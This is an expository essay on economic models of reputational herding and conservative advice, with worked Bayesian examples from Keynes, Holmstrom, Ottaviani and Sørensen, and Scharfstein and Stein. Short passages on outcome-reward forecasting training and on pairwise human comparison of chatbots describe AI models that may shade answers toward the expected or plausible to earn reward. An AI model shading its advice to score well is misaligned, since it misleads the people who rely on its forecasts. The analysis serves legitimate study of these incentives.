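# Reputational herding and conservative advice when advisors are judged by outcomes

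## How advisors are judged by results, and the concepts needed to analyse it

Reputational herding means giving the expected or prevailing advice, against one's own evidence, to protect one's reputation. Conservative advice is closely related: an advisor recommends the safe or customary option even though their own evidence favours the risky one for the client. Economists have built models of both since the 1980s. The advisors in these models usually have no stake in the decision and take no bribes. Their advice is distorted by outcome-based evaluation, the practice of judging advice by what happened afterwards rather than by the quality of the reasoning behind it. The subject now extends to AI, because developers train some models to forecast by rewarding them according to how events turn out.

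Suppose a food company asks a consultant about a new product. The directors like the plan, and four in five similar launches have succeeded, but the consultant's own market test went badly. If she warns the company, it will launch in one region instead of nationwide. Either way, everyone will know in a year whether the product sells. If she warns against it and it sells, she alone will have been wrong, whereas if she endorses it and it fails, everyone else will have been wrong too.

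Keynes gave the worldly view of an advisor's position in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936): "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." The line comes from a chapter on stock-market investment and refers to the long-term investor who answers to a committee, a board or a bank. Most people think such an investor is rash, and his success only confirms their belief. If he fails in the short run, which is very likely, they show him little mercy.

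Keynes's evaluators dislike unconventional behaviour in itself. The later models address the harder question of whether an advisor would still slant the advice if the evaluator were perfectly fair and wanted only to find out how good the advisor's information is.

### The parties and the order of events

The models share three roles. The advisor holds private information and gives a forecast or recommendation. The client acts on it and bears the consequences. The evaluator judges the advisor afterwards, and may be the client, an employer or the labour market.

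Events happen in a fixed order. At first, nobody knows the state, which is the relevant fact about the world (here, whether the product will sell). The advisor receives a signal, which is private evidence about the state, and then gives advice. The client acts. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator compares it with the advice and updates the advisor's reputation, which is the probability the evaluator currently assigns to the advisor having high ability. Ability is how informative the advisor's signals are. The evaluator does not know the advisor's ability, and in the basic models neither does the advisor.

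The evaluator can check whether the advice matched the outcome, but he never sees the advisor's signal, so he cannot check whether the advice matched the evidence the advisor had at the time. The rest of the analysis depends on this limit on what he can check. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) set out the standard model, in which sending a message has no direct effect on the advisor, who cares only about the reputation that the message and the outcome together produce.

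### Bayes' rule, used twice

The prior is the probability of the state before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior from the prior and the evidence. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) uses numbers in a laboratory experiment with coloured balls that also fit the product launch. The prior probability of success is 80%. Half of all consultants have high ability, and their market tests always give the right answer. The other half's tests come out good or bad with equal chance, whether or not the product would succeed.

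Imagine 100 such launches. Twenty fail. In ten of those failures the consultant is able and gets a bad test; in the other ten the test is worthless, and five come out bad. That makes 15 bad tests before failures. Of the 80 successes, 40 have an able consultant, who never gets a bad test, and 40 have a worthless test, which comes out bad 20 times. So there are 35 bad tests in all, and 15 of them precede a failure:

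P(failure | bad test) = (0.75 × 0.20) / (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

The bad test has raised the probability of failure from 20% to 43%. Success is still more likely, but the client would want to know about the test. If a national launch earns 10 million when the product sells and loses 20 million when it does not, the expected result falls from a gain of 4 million before the test to a loss of nearly 3 million after it. An advisor who reports only the best guess can therefore do real damage, because evidence too weak to change the best guess can still change the right decision. Whether the best guess changes also depends on the prior. If launches of this kind had succeeded only 60% of the time, the same bad test would have raised the probability of failure to 67%, making failure the more likely result.

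The evaluator also applies the rule to judge the consultant's ability. Suppose he believes that she reports her test honestly. Of the 15 cases in which a warning precedes a failure, ten involve an able consultant, so her reputation rises from one half to two thirds. If she warns and the product sells, her reputation drops to zero, since an able consultant's test is never wrong in this example. Similarly, if she endorses the product, her reputation rises to two thirds if it sells and drops to zero if it flops. Unlike Keynes's committee, this evaluator gives the same credit for a correct warning as for a correct endorsement.

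In an equilibrium, the advisor chooses advice in the way that is best for her given how the evaluator interprets it, and the evaluator is right about how she turns signals into advice. In a separating equilibrium, each signal leads to different advice, so the advice reveals the signal. In a pooling equilibrium, the advisor gives the same advice whatever the signal. The evaluator then learns nothing about her ability, so her reputation stays at one half whether or not the product sells.

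Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a pooling equilibrium always exists in this kind of model. If the evaluator expects advice to be uninformative, no advice can improve the advisor's reputation, so she gains nothing by making it informative. A separating equilibrium exists only if reputation alone makes a consultant with a bad test result prefer to report it.

### Where career concerns come from

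Advisors who are judged by results have what economists call career concerns, because their present performance changes their reputation, which changes their future rewards. The formal idea goes back to *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom 1999). Holmstrom wrote the paper in April 1982 for a volume that never appeared, and a journal published it 17 years later with only minor corrections.

Holmstrom started from the economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers need no elaborate contracts because concern for their reputation in the labour market is enough to make them behave well. In the model, a manager's output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the talent, including the manager. Employers pay a wage equal to the output they expect in each period, so a good result today raises later pay. The manager therefore works hard to appear more talented. Employers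 expect this effort and allow for it when judging talent, but the manager has to keep it up because slacking would look like a lack of talent. The incentive is strongest early in a career and fades as the record grows, unless talent keeps changing. Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow assumptions, but career concerns do some good in this half of the paper.

Career concerns do harm in the half of Holmstrom's paper that deals with risk. Much of a manager's talent lies in telling good investments from bad, so each investment is also a test of the manager. In the sharpest example, a single project pays +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. An untalented manager's project succeeds half the time. A talented manager's succeeds with probability *s*. The manager sees *s* before deciding whether to invest, but the firm knows only that it could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm wants the manager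 to invest whenever *s* is above one half.

Suppose the manager is talented with probability one half, and the market assumes that the manager follows the firm's rule. Managers who invest then have an average *s* of 0.75. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the manager's reputation to 0.60 and a failure cuts it to 0.33. If *s* is barely above one half, the project will succeed about half the time, so investing gives an expected reputation of about 0.47. Doing nothing keeps it at 0.50, so the manager does nothing. On these numbers, investing becomes worthwhile for the manager only once *s* reaches 0.75.

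If the market comes to expect investment only above 0.75, it judges managers who invest by a higher average. A manager at 0.75 is now the weakest of that group, so the threshold rises again. Holmstrom showed that in the only equilibrium, the manager never invests. The manager is not averse to risk and is cautious only because of how others will interpret a failure. The result depends on the manager being unable to prove what *s* was, and on not investing leaving the manager's reputation unchanged.

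Ottaviani and Sørensen credit this part of Holmstrom's paper with the first reputational model in which ability means having a more precise signal. Holmstrom also noted an exception to conservative behaviour, since managers who know they are better than their reputation might take risks to prove it.

### Copying others because they know something

People also follow one another because earlier choices reveal information, even when reputation is not at stake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior odds slightly favour A, 51 to 49. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private signal of equal quality, and each sees where the earlier ones went. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person infers that signal, which cancels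 out her own, so she follows the prior and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named this pattern an informational cascade. It occurs when someone who has watched others act does best to copy them, whatever his or her own signal. In the simplest version, each person adopts or rejects some behaviour, and both states are equally likely beforehand. The chance that a cascade has begun after ten people is then above 99.9%, even when the signals are barely better than coin tosses. With signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula implies that about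 a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice.

Everyone in a cascade tries to make the best choice for themselves and keeps the full benefit of getting it right. Banerjee contrasted this with Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), in which managers imitate one another to look able to an employer. Both are called "herding", which has caused much confusion, and observers may not be able to tell from behaviour which kind is occurring. In a comment on the 1990 paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that either kind can occur without the other, and that in one simple case the two produce identical choices.

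Cascades and reputational herding respond differently to a change in what people can see. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares a queue in which people see only earlier choices with one in which they also see the earlier signals. In the second queue, evidence accumulates and people eventually settle on the right choice. But asking advisors for their evidence is not enough to stop reputational herding, because an advisor protecting a reputation may have good reason to hide her signal, whereas a diner in a cascade has none.

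### Which outcomes come to light

In the product launch, the result becomes known whatever the consultant writes. The same is generally true of forecasts. A company reports its earnings and an election produces a winner no matter what anyone predicted, so the evaluator can score every forecast against the facts. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the advisor's report changes neither the state nor what the evaluator can observe about it.

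The outcome that would test a recommendation is often never observed. If a doctor advises against an operation and the patient takes the advice, nobody finds out how the operation would have gone. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models this case. An expert recommends a risky or a safe option. The client always carries out safe advice, and carries out risky advice with a probability that rises with the expert's reputation. Only risky advice that is carried out produces a success or a failure. If the expert gives safe advice or the client rejects risky advice, there is no outcome to observe, and the expert's reputation does not change.

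If the company cancels the launch whenever the consultant warns against it, her warning can't be publicly proved wrong. Only an endorsement can, so she has a reason to favour caution. If the result were visible whatever she advised, she would instead have a reason to favour the popular plan.

How well the cancelled launch protects her reputation depends on how the evaluator interprets a warning when there is no result to check it against. In Holmstrom's example, the warning should not change his opinion, because talented and untalented managers see the same distribution of *s*. In the launch example, it should lower her reputation from 0.50 to 0.29, because able consultants get bad tests 20% of the time and the others 50% of the time. The claim that reputation stays the same after safe advice is therefore an assumption about evaluators. It is plausible for many of them, but it does not follow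 from the missing outcome.

### Training on an outcome reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program gives the answer a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An outcome reward depends on what actually happened. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting, stores each prediction until the event resolves, then computes the reward and updates the model.

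That loop could produce cautious or conventional answers even if the model isn't trying to look able. This could happen because the reward is highest for the most likely call, or because the model stops trying options that went badly early on, so its estimates of them stay too low.

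## Why an advisor who wants to look accurate says what was expected

The consultant in the product launch would hide her bad test result, because even after that result an endorsement is more likely than a warning to prove correct. If the evaluator assumes she reports the result truthfully, a warning gives her a 43% chance of a reputation of two thirds and a 57% chance of a reputation of zero, so her expected reputation is 0.29. An endorsement reverses those odds and raises it to 0.38.

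In that example, some tests were always right and the rest were no better than coin tosses. The binary model in Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* also allows abilities between these extremes, and it gives the exact point at which the prior becomes too strong for an honest report.

### The condition for honest advice

The model has two states (the product sells or fails), two signals (a good or bad test) and two levels of ability. The advisor's ability, *t*, is the probability that her test reveals the truth. Otherwise the result is a coin toss, so the test is right with probability (1 + *t*)/2. The advisor and the evaluator know only the average ability, E*t*, so the advisor believes her test is right with probability (1 + E*t*)/2.

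Call the prior probability of success *q*, and suppose the evaluator believes that she reports her test honestly. Her reputation rises to some level *R* if the report matches the outcome and falls to some level *W* if it does not. The two levels are the same for good and bad reports, because tests are equally reliable in both states. Her expected reputation is therefore

*W* + (*R* − *W*) × P(the report proves right),

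and she does best to make whichever report is more likely to prove right. After a bad test, that is the honest report only if failure is now at least as likely as success:

(1 − *q*) × (1 + E*t*)/2 ≥ *q* × (1 − E*t*)/2.

This simplifies to *q* ≤ (1 + E*t*)/2. The same steps for a good test give *q* ≥ (1 − E*t*)/2. An equilibrium with honest reports therefore exists only if

(1 − E*t*)/2 ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + E*t*)/2.

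The strongest expectation an advisor's test can overturn is set by the test's average reliability. A test that is right 70% of the time can overturn an expectation of 60%, but not one of 80%.

Suppose that the two abilities are 0.2 and 0.6 and are equally likely. The less able advisor's test is then right 60% of the time and the abler one's 80%. Average ability is 0.4, so honesty needs a prior between 0.3 and 0.7. By Bayes' rule, a correct report raises her reputation from 0.50 to 0.57 and a wrong one cuts it to 0.33. Now let the prior be 0.8 and the test bad. Her own probability of success falls to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and her two choices are worth:

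- honest report ("it will fail"): 0.37 × 0.57 + 0.63 × 0.33 ≈ 0.42
- expected report ("it will sell"): 0.63 × 0.57 + 0.37 × 0.33 ≈ 0.48

Even the false report leaves her below 0.50, because a bad test is evidence that she is less able. When four products in five sell, able advisors get bad tests 32% of the time and less able ones 44%. The evaluator gets all of that evidence from an honest report but only part of it from a false one.

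An evaluator who works this out will stop treating "it will sell" as evidence. Outside the honest range the only equilibrium is pooling, which leaves the advisor's reputation at 0.50. Honest reporting would also have given her 0.50 on average across good and bad tests. So if she values each gain in reputation equally, distorting her advice doesn't benefit her over the long run, and she is tempted to do it only after she has seen a bad test.

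Within the range, honesty is possible but not guaranteed. With a prior of 0.6, the same advisor could be in any of three equilibria. In one she is honest, and in another her advice carries no information. In the third she always reports a good test result but reports a bad one only two thirds of the time. The theory still broadly predicts more truthful advice when the state is more uncertain, and Meloso and colleagues found this pattern in their laboratory experiment.

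### When the client loses

If the advisor reports honestly, the client puts the probability of success at 0.90 after a good report and 0.63 after a bad one. If the advisor always predicts success, the client learns nothing and stays at the prior of 0.80. This harms the client only if the missing information would have changed its decision, which requires its threshold for acting to lie between 0.63 and 0.90. A company willing to launch at any probability above 0.50 will launch in every case, and one that requires 0.95 never will.

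With the earlier figures, a gain of 10 million against a loss of 20 million, the threshold is two thirds, which falls inside that range. Without informative advice, the company launches every time and earns 4 million on average. With honest reports, it would skip the 38% of launches that follow a bad test, which lose about 1 million each on average, and its average earnings would rise to 4.4 million.

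Uniformly optimistic advice can also make a company too cautious. If a failure costs 60 million, the company needs a probability of success of at least 0.86 to launch, so it won't launch on the prior alone. An honest good report would justify a launch, and honest reports would be worth 2 million per product on average. But this advisor predicts success every time, so a sensible company ignores her and launches nothing. A company that believes her does even worse, because it launches every product and loses an average of 4 million on each.

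### Evidence that comes in degrees

The result of a market test can usually fall anywhere from disastrous to encouraging, and the advisor can report any point in that range. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that complete honesty in the binary model depends on excluding these intermediate results. With two signals, the only possible lie is a complete reversal, and an advisor may prefer the truth to a lie that large. With continuous signals, she can distort the report slightly. Honesty then requires that no slight change in either direction would improve her expected reputation, whatever signal she receives.

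An advisor who wants to look accurate is almost never fully honest. This result holds for any signal structure, subject to some smoothness conditions, in which her report and the outcome together reveal something about her ability. Full honesty then fails for an open and dense set of priors and preferences over reputation. This means that where honesty fails, small enough changes to the prior or to her preferences do not restore it, and where it holds, an arbitrarily small change can destroy it.

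They give two exceptions, both rather artificial. In one, the state can be any number on a continuous scale, and each signal is either exactly right or pure noise. An advisor whose signal is 140 then knows that 140 has some chance of being exactly right and that any other number has none. In the other, there is no prior information, so no answer is more expected than another.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, the advisor shades toward the prior. The clearest case is in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), where the prior and the signal both follow bell curves. Suppose everyone expects first-year sales of 100,000 units, a forecaster's own survey points to 140,000, and the survey and the prior are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is the midpoint, 120,000. Bayes' rule alone moves her this far toward the prior. This is why honest forecasts vary less than outcomes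 do, a pattern the popular press often mistakes for herding.

If she forecasts 120,000, an evaluator who trusts her will infer that her survey showed 140,000. The closer sales come to 140,000, the more precise he will think her information is. But she expects sales of 120,000, so she expects her survey to look 20,000 too high. She would rather he believed it had shown 120,000. An honest forecaster whose survey showed 120,000 would forecast 110,000, so she forecasts that instead. In general, if an honest forecast gives the signal a weight of *w* and the prior a weight of 1 − *w*, the shaded forecast gives the signal a weight of only *w*². *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains the temptation as a wish to pass off a prediction based partly on public knowledge as one based entirely on private information.

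Suppose instead that the evaluator commits in advance to judging her only by the gap between forecast and sales. She would then report 120,000, because that minimizes the expected gap. In the binary model, an advisor who wants to look able and one who earns a fee for each correct call both name the most likely state, so their reports don't reveal which motive they have. When the forecast is a number, only the advisor rewarded for a small error reports honestly. The wish to look able distorts the forecast because the evaluator, reasonably, tries to work out how good her evidence was.

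Advisors who shade their reports toward the expected outcome can make them more extreme. In *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), a signal can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with its sign giving the direction of the evidence and its distance from zero the strength. If the prior is fairly balanced, advisors want to claim a more moderate signal than they have. If it strongly favours success, all of them want to claim a more favourable signal, including those whose evidence was already good. An evaluator who believed them would then sometimes be more confident of success than the evidence warranted.

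### Why discounting does not bring the information back

An evaluator who knows about shading might try to correct for it. If he expects a forecast of 110,000 from a survey of 140,000, he can multiply the forecast's distance from 100,000 by four instead of two. But then the forecaster has to say 105,000 to make him infer a survey of 120,000. If he corrects for that as well, she says 102,500. Each correction halves the distance again, and they never reach a point where every survey leads to a different forecast and he correctly infers the survey from each one.

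The forecaster can still give vaguer advice. In the bell-curve model, there is always an equilibrium in which she reveals only whether her survey came in above or below the prior expectation. If that expectation is 100,000 units and the standard deviation of the prior is 40,000, she forecasts either about 123,000 or about 77,000. She gives the higher forecast if her survey pointed to 104,000 and she privately expects 102,000, and also if it pointed to 200,000 and she privately expects 150,000.

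When the forecast is 123,000, sales average 123,000, so the evaluator is not fooled. Some forecasters who give that number have overstated what they believe and others have understated it, and the errors cancel out. But the evaluator can't tell them apart, because they all gave the same forecast. The client gets a vaguer forecast than the forecaster could have given, and future employers learn less about her ability. Forecasters are therefore tempted to shade toward the prior when evaluators are trusting, but with fully rational evaluators the typical result is imprecise advice with no overall slant.

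Discounting does work if something stops the process before the forecasts converge. Marinovic and colleagues study forecasters who care about their reputation but also compete for a prize for accuracy. As long as the forecasters don't care too much about reputation, they shade their forecasts by a fixed proportion. If everyone knows that a forecaster gives her survey a weight of one quarter, the client can infer from a forecast of 110,000 that the survey showed 140,000, and so recover the honest forecast of 120,000. When forecasters care enough about reputation, this equilibrium disappears and forecasts become coarse again. In practice, the client would also need to know the forecaster's incentives and the quality of her information quite precisely to make the correction.

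*Professional advice* shows that, under the signal structure it assumes, advisors never use more than two messages in any equilibrium. They can at best convey the direction of their evidence, but not its strength. Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand and average ability is 0.5. After seeing her signal, the advisor may put the probability of success anywhere between 25% and 75%. The client learns only whether the advisor's estimate is above or below 50%, so the client's own estimate becomes 62.5% or 37.5%.

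Ottaviani and Sørensen find that, at this average ability, the advisor can convey information only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%. In the binary model with the same average ability, she can be honest when the prior is anywhere from 25% to 75%. The strongest signals are equally informative in the two models, but most signals in the continuous model are weaker, and the advisor can't credibly say whether hers is strong or weak. In this continuous two-state example, no advisor, however well regarded, can convey anything if the prior is below one third or above two thirds.

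Inside the narrow range, advisors can look like contrarians to an outsider. When the prior probability of success is 50.5%, in one equilibrium advisors predict failure unless their evidence for success is fairly strong (above 0.33 on the scale from −1 to 1). Some therefore predict failure even though they think success is more likely than the prior. The evaluator knows that advisors with weak evidence for success also predict failure, so a wrong prediction of failure damages an advisor's reputation less than a wrong prediction of success. This makes up for failure being slightly less likely.

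A better reputation widens the range of priors at which an advisor can convey information in the two-state example, but it doesn't always make her advice more useful. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare advisors with average abilities of 0.50 and 0.49 at that same prior. The client's probability of success rises to 67.06% when the better-regarded advisor predicts success, and to 67.07% when the other does. A client whose threshold lies between those figures should hire the advisor with the worse reputation. The gap is tiny, but it rules out any general claim that better-regarded advisors give more informative advice.

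The two-message limit and the narrow range depend on the assumed signal structure and should not be read as estimates for real advisors. An equilibrium with three messages exists under a different structure, in which poor information more often produces extreme signals. In the bell-curve model, the forecaster can always reveal the direction of her signal, even when the prior is very strong, because some signals are strong enough to overcome it. The loss of some information is a much more general result than the number of messages.

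### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that the advisor knows no more about her ability than the evaluator does. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that this assumption is hard to maintain over a career. An advisor who hides part of her evidence can still check all of it against the outcome, so she learns about her own ability faster than anyone else. If she knows she is good, she has a reason to exaggerate how far her evidence departs from the prior, which can offset or reverse the tendency to give advice close to it.

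The model also covers only a single piece of advice. Klein and Mylovanov (2017), in *Will truth out?*, extend it to a long series and find that a sufficiently patient advisor with a long enough horizon also has incentives to report her true opinion, which work against the incentive to say what was expected. This result is more encouraging for someone who forecasts every quarter for decades than for a consultant who may get one large assignment from each client.

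Most advisors care about more than reputation, if only because they want the client to do well. In the binary model, a modest stake in the project can be enough to offset the temptation to hide a bad test. Suppose the consultant would earn an extra 1 million in future fees if her ability were known for certain to be high rather than low. With a prior of 0.8, hiding the bad test then gains her about 63,000. If the client trusts her and launches, its expected loss is about 1.05 million. A share of roughly 6% in the project's profits and losses would therefore cancel her gain.

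In *Professional Advice*, the working paper behind the 2006 article, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) studied an advisor who cares about both accuracy and reputation. They found that when her signals are continuous, any weight on reputation, however small, rules out full honesty. Shading her report slightly away from the truth barely reduces its accuracy but still brings a real gain in reputation. Her messages therefore remain coarse. Ottaviani and Sørensen conjectured, but did not prove, that the messages become finer as she cares more about accuracy.

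*Reputational cheap talk* shows that competition between advisors does not change what they report if they speak simultaneously, their signals are independent once the state is known, and each one's reward depends on the abilities of all of them. One advisor's report then reveals nothing about another's ability, so each faces the same choice as she would alone. This result does not cover contests in which the prize goes to the closest forecast, which encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

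*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) challenges the assumption that reputation is itself the reward. In its model, a judge has to choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the state and a quack who knows nothing. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The judge has a rough signal of her own and can rule out any claim too far from it. Moderate claims are less likely to be ruled out, so both speakers are tempted to make them.

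Sometimes neither claim is ruled out and the judge has no reason to prefer either speaker. If she then tosses a coin, the expert still has an incentive to lean toward what was expected. If she favours the more extreme claim, she can exactly offset the advantage of moderation. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth. The main application is training chatbots by having people compare two answers and pick one, where one chatbot has access to the relevant information and the other can only produce something plausible.

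This qualification matters, since advisors often care about reputation only because it gets them hired. Hörner and Onuchic show that the expert still tells the truth when the expert is imperfectly informed and the quack knows something. But this result depends on how judges break ties, and they have nothing to gain from breaking them in favour of extreme claims. A human rater who leans toward the more familiar-sounding answer would bring the original problem back.

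The last assumption is that the evaluator always learns the state, whatever the advisor says. Judging advisors by outcomes tempts them to shade their advice, but their advice is even less informative when the evaluator never sees the outcome. In the 2002 working paper, an evaluator who sees only the advice learns nothing about the state, unless the prior is exactly balanced. Every advisor then expects the same reputation from a given message, whatever her signal, so all of them prefer the same message. When the outcome will become known, an advisor with a bad test thinks failure more likely than one with a good test does, so she is more willing to predict it. The client can learn from the advice only because of this difference between advisors. The difference is weaker when the advice affects how much the evaluator later learns, as it does in Camara and Dupuis, in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending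 Inaction*, and in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of risky and safe recommendations.

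## Following earlier advisors and standard practice

So far, the evaluator has compared only one consultant's report with the outcome. Many evaluators also know what other advisors said, and this changes how they interpret a mistake. A consultant who was wrong when the rest were right probably isn't very good, but if they were all wrong, the market may have turned in a way nobody could have foreseen. An advisor who goes along with her colleagues therefore has an excuse if her advice turns out to be wrong.

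Scharfstein and Stein turned this idea into a model of two managers who decide, one after the other, whether to make the same investment. The second manager sees the first one's decision but not the information behind it. Neither knows their own ability, and both care only about how able they will look in the end. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) explain in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that the return becomes known whether or not anyone invests. The managers are therefore in the same position as forecasters.

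### Wrong together or wrong alone

The key assumption is that two able managers always receive the same signal, so misleading evidence misleads them both. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes that able managers "observe a piece of the same truth", while the others see unrelated noise.

Suppose a company hires two consultants to assess a product that is equally likely to sell or fail. Half of all consultants are able, and their market tests are right 80% of the time. The other half's tests are right 50% of the time. The first consultant predicts that the product will sell, but the second consultant's test indicates that it will fail.

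A lone mistake would lower the second consultant's reputation from 0.50 to 0.13. Suppose 400 pairs of consultants, 100 for each combination of abilities, assess a product that sells. Two able consultants never disagree. The first consultant gets a good test and the second a bad one in 40 of the pairs where only the first is able, 10 where only the second is, and 25 where neither is. The second consultant is therefore able in only 10 of the 75 pairs where she alone is wrong, or about 0.13 of them.

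If 400 pairs of consultants test a product that fails, both tests wrongly come out good in 65 pairs: 20 where both consultants are able, 10 where only the first is, 10 where only the second is, and 25 where neither is. The second consultant is able in 30 of those 65 pairs, so a shared mistake leaves her reputation at 0.46. The table shows all the possibilities, assuming the evaluator takes both reports at face value.

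| Second consultant's report | Reputation if able consultants err together | Reputation if all errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Right, agreeing with the first | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Right, contradicting the first | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, agreeing with the first | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Wrong, contradicting the first | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The first consultant's good test and the second's bad test cancel out, so the second consultant still thinks success and failure are equally likely. If able consultants make the same mistakes, her expected reputation is 0.33 if she reports her bad test and 0.56 if she copies the first consultant. If their mistakes are independent, her expected reputation is 0.45 either way.

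Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, describe this as a model in which failing with the herd is better than succeeding alone, which was Keynes's point. That is true if most consultants are able but the product is hard to predict, though not in this example, where a correct lone warning gives the second consultant a reputation of 0.53 and a shared mistake gives 0.46. Suppose instead that four in five consultants are able and their tests are right only 60% of the time. A shared mistake then raises the second consultant's reputation from 0.80 to 0.87, because agreement suggests that both are able, while a correct lone warning lowers it to 0.53.

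But an evaluator who understands the second consultant's incentives will expect her to copy, so he will learn nothing from her agreement and leave her reputation at 0.50 whatever happens. She still prefers that to the 0.33 she can expect from a warning. In equilibrium, then, she copies because she fears being the only one who is wrong, but a shared mistake never makes her look better. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest that her imitation also protects the first consultant's reputation, but it would do so only if the evaluator mistook copying for independent agreement. If he expects copying, he judges the first consultant on her own report.

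When more consultants report in turn, they all copy the first. A hundred unanimous reports would then be based on a single test, which is right 65% of the time in the original example.

The model shows only that the second manager's decision carries no information. As Moreno de Barreda notes, the second manager could equally well do the opposite of the first every time. Scharfstein and Stein derive imitation by assuming that managers who are indifferent between investments pick the one that is better for their investors.

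The excuse also depends on which consultants tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose able consultants do their own research, while less able ones all rely on the same trade magazine and so always agree. An evaluator who believed this would judge the second consultant more harshly for a shared mistake than for a lone one. With the original numbers, the second consultant's reputation would be 0.19 if both consultants were wrong and 0.39 if only the second was.

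Advisors who report jointly have a similar reason to hide disagreement. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of models of expert advice, describes work by Visser and Swank on committees whose members want the same thing from a decision but also care about their reputations. The members present a united front, and their concern for reputation can distort the decision.

### Copying without shared errors

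Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their 2000 comment that, in this model, herding requires this only at one prior probability of success. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that managers learn nothing about their own ability from the signal they receive. When favorable and unfavorable signals are equally reliable, this assumption holds only if success and failure are equally likely.

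The binary model from the previous section shows what happens at other priors. Ability is either 0.2 or 0.6, tests are right 70% of the time on average, and an advisor can report honestly if the prior is between 0.3 and 0.7. All errors are independent. Suppose the prior probability of success is 0.55. The first consultant gets a good test and reports it, which raises the probability to

(0.55 × 0.70) / (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30) = 0.385 / 0.520 ≈ 0.74.

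This is now the second consultant's prior, and it lies outside the honest range. If her test result is bad, it cancels the first consultant's result and brings her estimate back to 0.55, so success is still more likely than failure. If the evaluator trusted her, her expected reputation would be 0.44 for an honest warning and 0.46 for copying the first consultant. She therefore says "it will sell" whatever her test result, and the evaluator learns to ignore her advice.

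If the first consultant had predicted failure, the probability of success would have dropped to 0.34. That is inside the honest range, so the second consultant could have reported either result.

The second consultant's test is as strong as the first one's, so a conflicting result only restores the original prior. If that prior leaned even slightly toward success or failure, she copies a first prediction that matches it. She can report her own result honestly after either prediction only if the prior was exactly 0.50. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that in a long enough line of advisors, copying eventually starts whatever the prior, much as in an informational cascade.

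An exactly balanced prior doesn't guarantee honest advice either if some tests are inconclusive. To put numbers on an example from the comment, suppose one test in five is inconclusive and the rest work as in the table's second column. The first consultant says "it will sell" after a good test and half the time after an inconclusive one, so that prediction raises the probability of success to 0.62. A bad test then lowers the second consultant's estimate to 0.47, but she still predicts success even though she thinks failure is slightly more likely.

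She does so because of how the evaluator would interpret a mistake. If he expects an endorsement after a good or a blank test, a wrong endorsement may only mean that her test was blank, and it leaves her reputation at 0.38. A wrong warning would leave it at 0.29. Her expected reputation is 0.47 if she endorses and 0.46 if she warns. If he instead expected a warning after a blank test, consultants with blank tests would prefer to endorse, which leaves no informative pattern of reports that consultants would follow.

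In other cases, advisors herd only if able advisors make the same errors. One example is an advisor with some private knowledge of her own ability. With the table's numbers, suppose she puts her chance of being able at 0.60, while everyone else puts it at 0.50. Her estimate is high enough for her to contradict the first consultant if errors are independent, which requires at least 0.55, but not if able consultants err together, which requires at least 0.67.

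In the most extreme case, an advisor follows an earlier one despite having proof that the earlier advice was wrong. Suppose able consultants find proof of how a product will do 20% of the time and other consultants 10% of the time. The first consultant, who has a 60% chance of being able, endorses the product. The second then finds proof that it will fail. If errors are independent, warning the client will raise her reputation from 0.50 to 0.67 when the product fails. But if two able consultants always see the same evidence, her warning would mean that they can't both be able, and her reputation would fall to 0.46 even though she was right. She therefore endorses a product that she knows will fail. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this is more likely when the first advisor is well regarded and when able advisors are not much better than the rest.

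Shared errors could even make an advisor copy a decision about something unrelated. If two managers are considering unrelated investments, the first manager's choice doesn't help predict the return on the second investment, so with independent errors the second manager would have no reason to copy it. But if able managers' signals were still correlated, agreement would remain a sign of ability, and the second manager would have a reason to conform. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that signals about unrelated decisions would be correlated this way.

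### When copying costs the client something

In the earlier example, the second consultant had a prior of 0.55 before her colleague endorsed the product. If she reported honestly, the client would put the probability of success at 0.87 after a second good test and 0.55 after a bad one. Because she copies her colleague, the client's estimate stays at 0.74. Her copying harms the client only if its threshold for launching lies between 0.55 and 0.87.

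With the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 million or a loss of 20 million, the company launches after the first report and earns 2.2 million on average. If the second report were honest, the company would cancel the 40% of these launches where the tests conflict, which lose an average of 3.5 million, and its average earnings would rise to 3.6 million.

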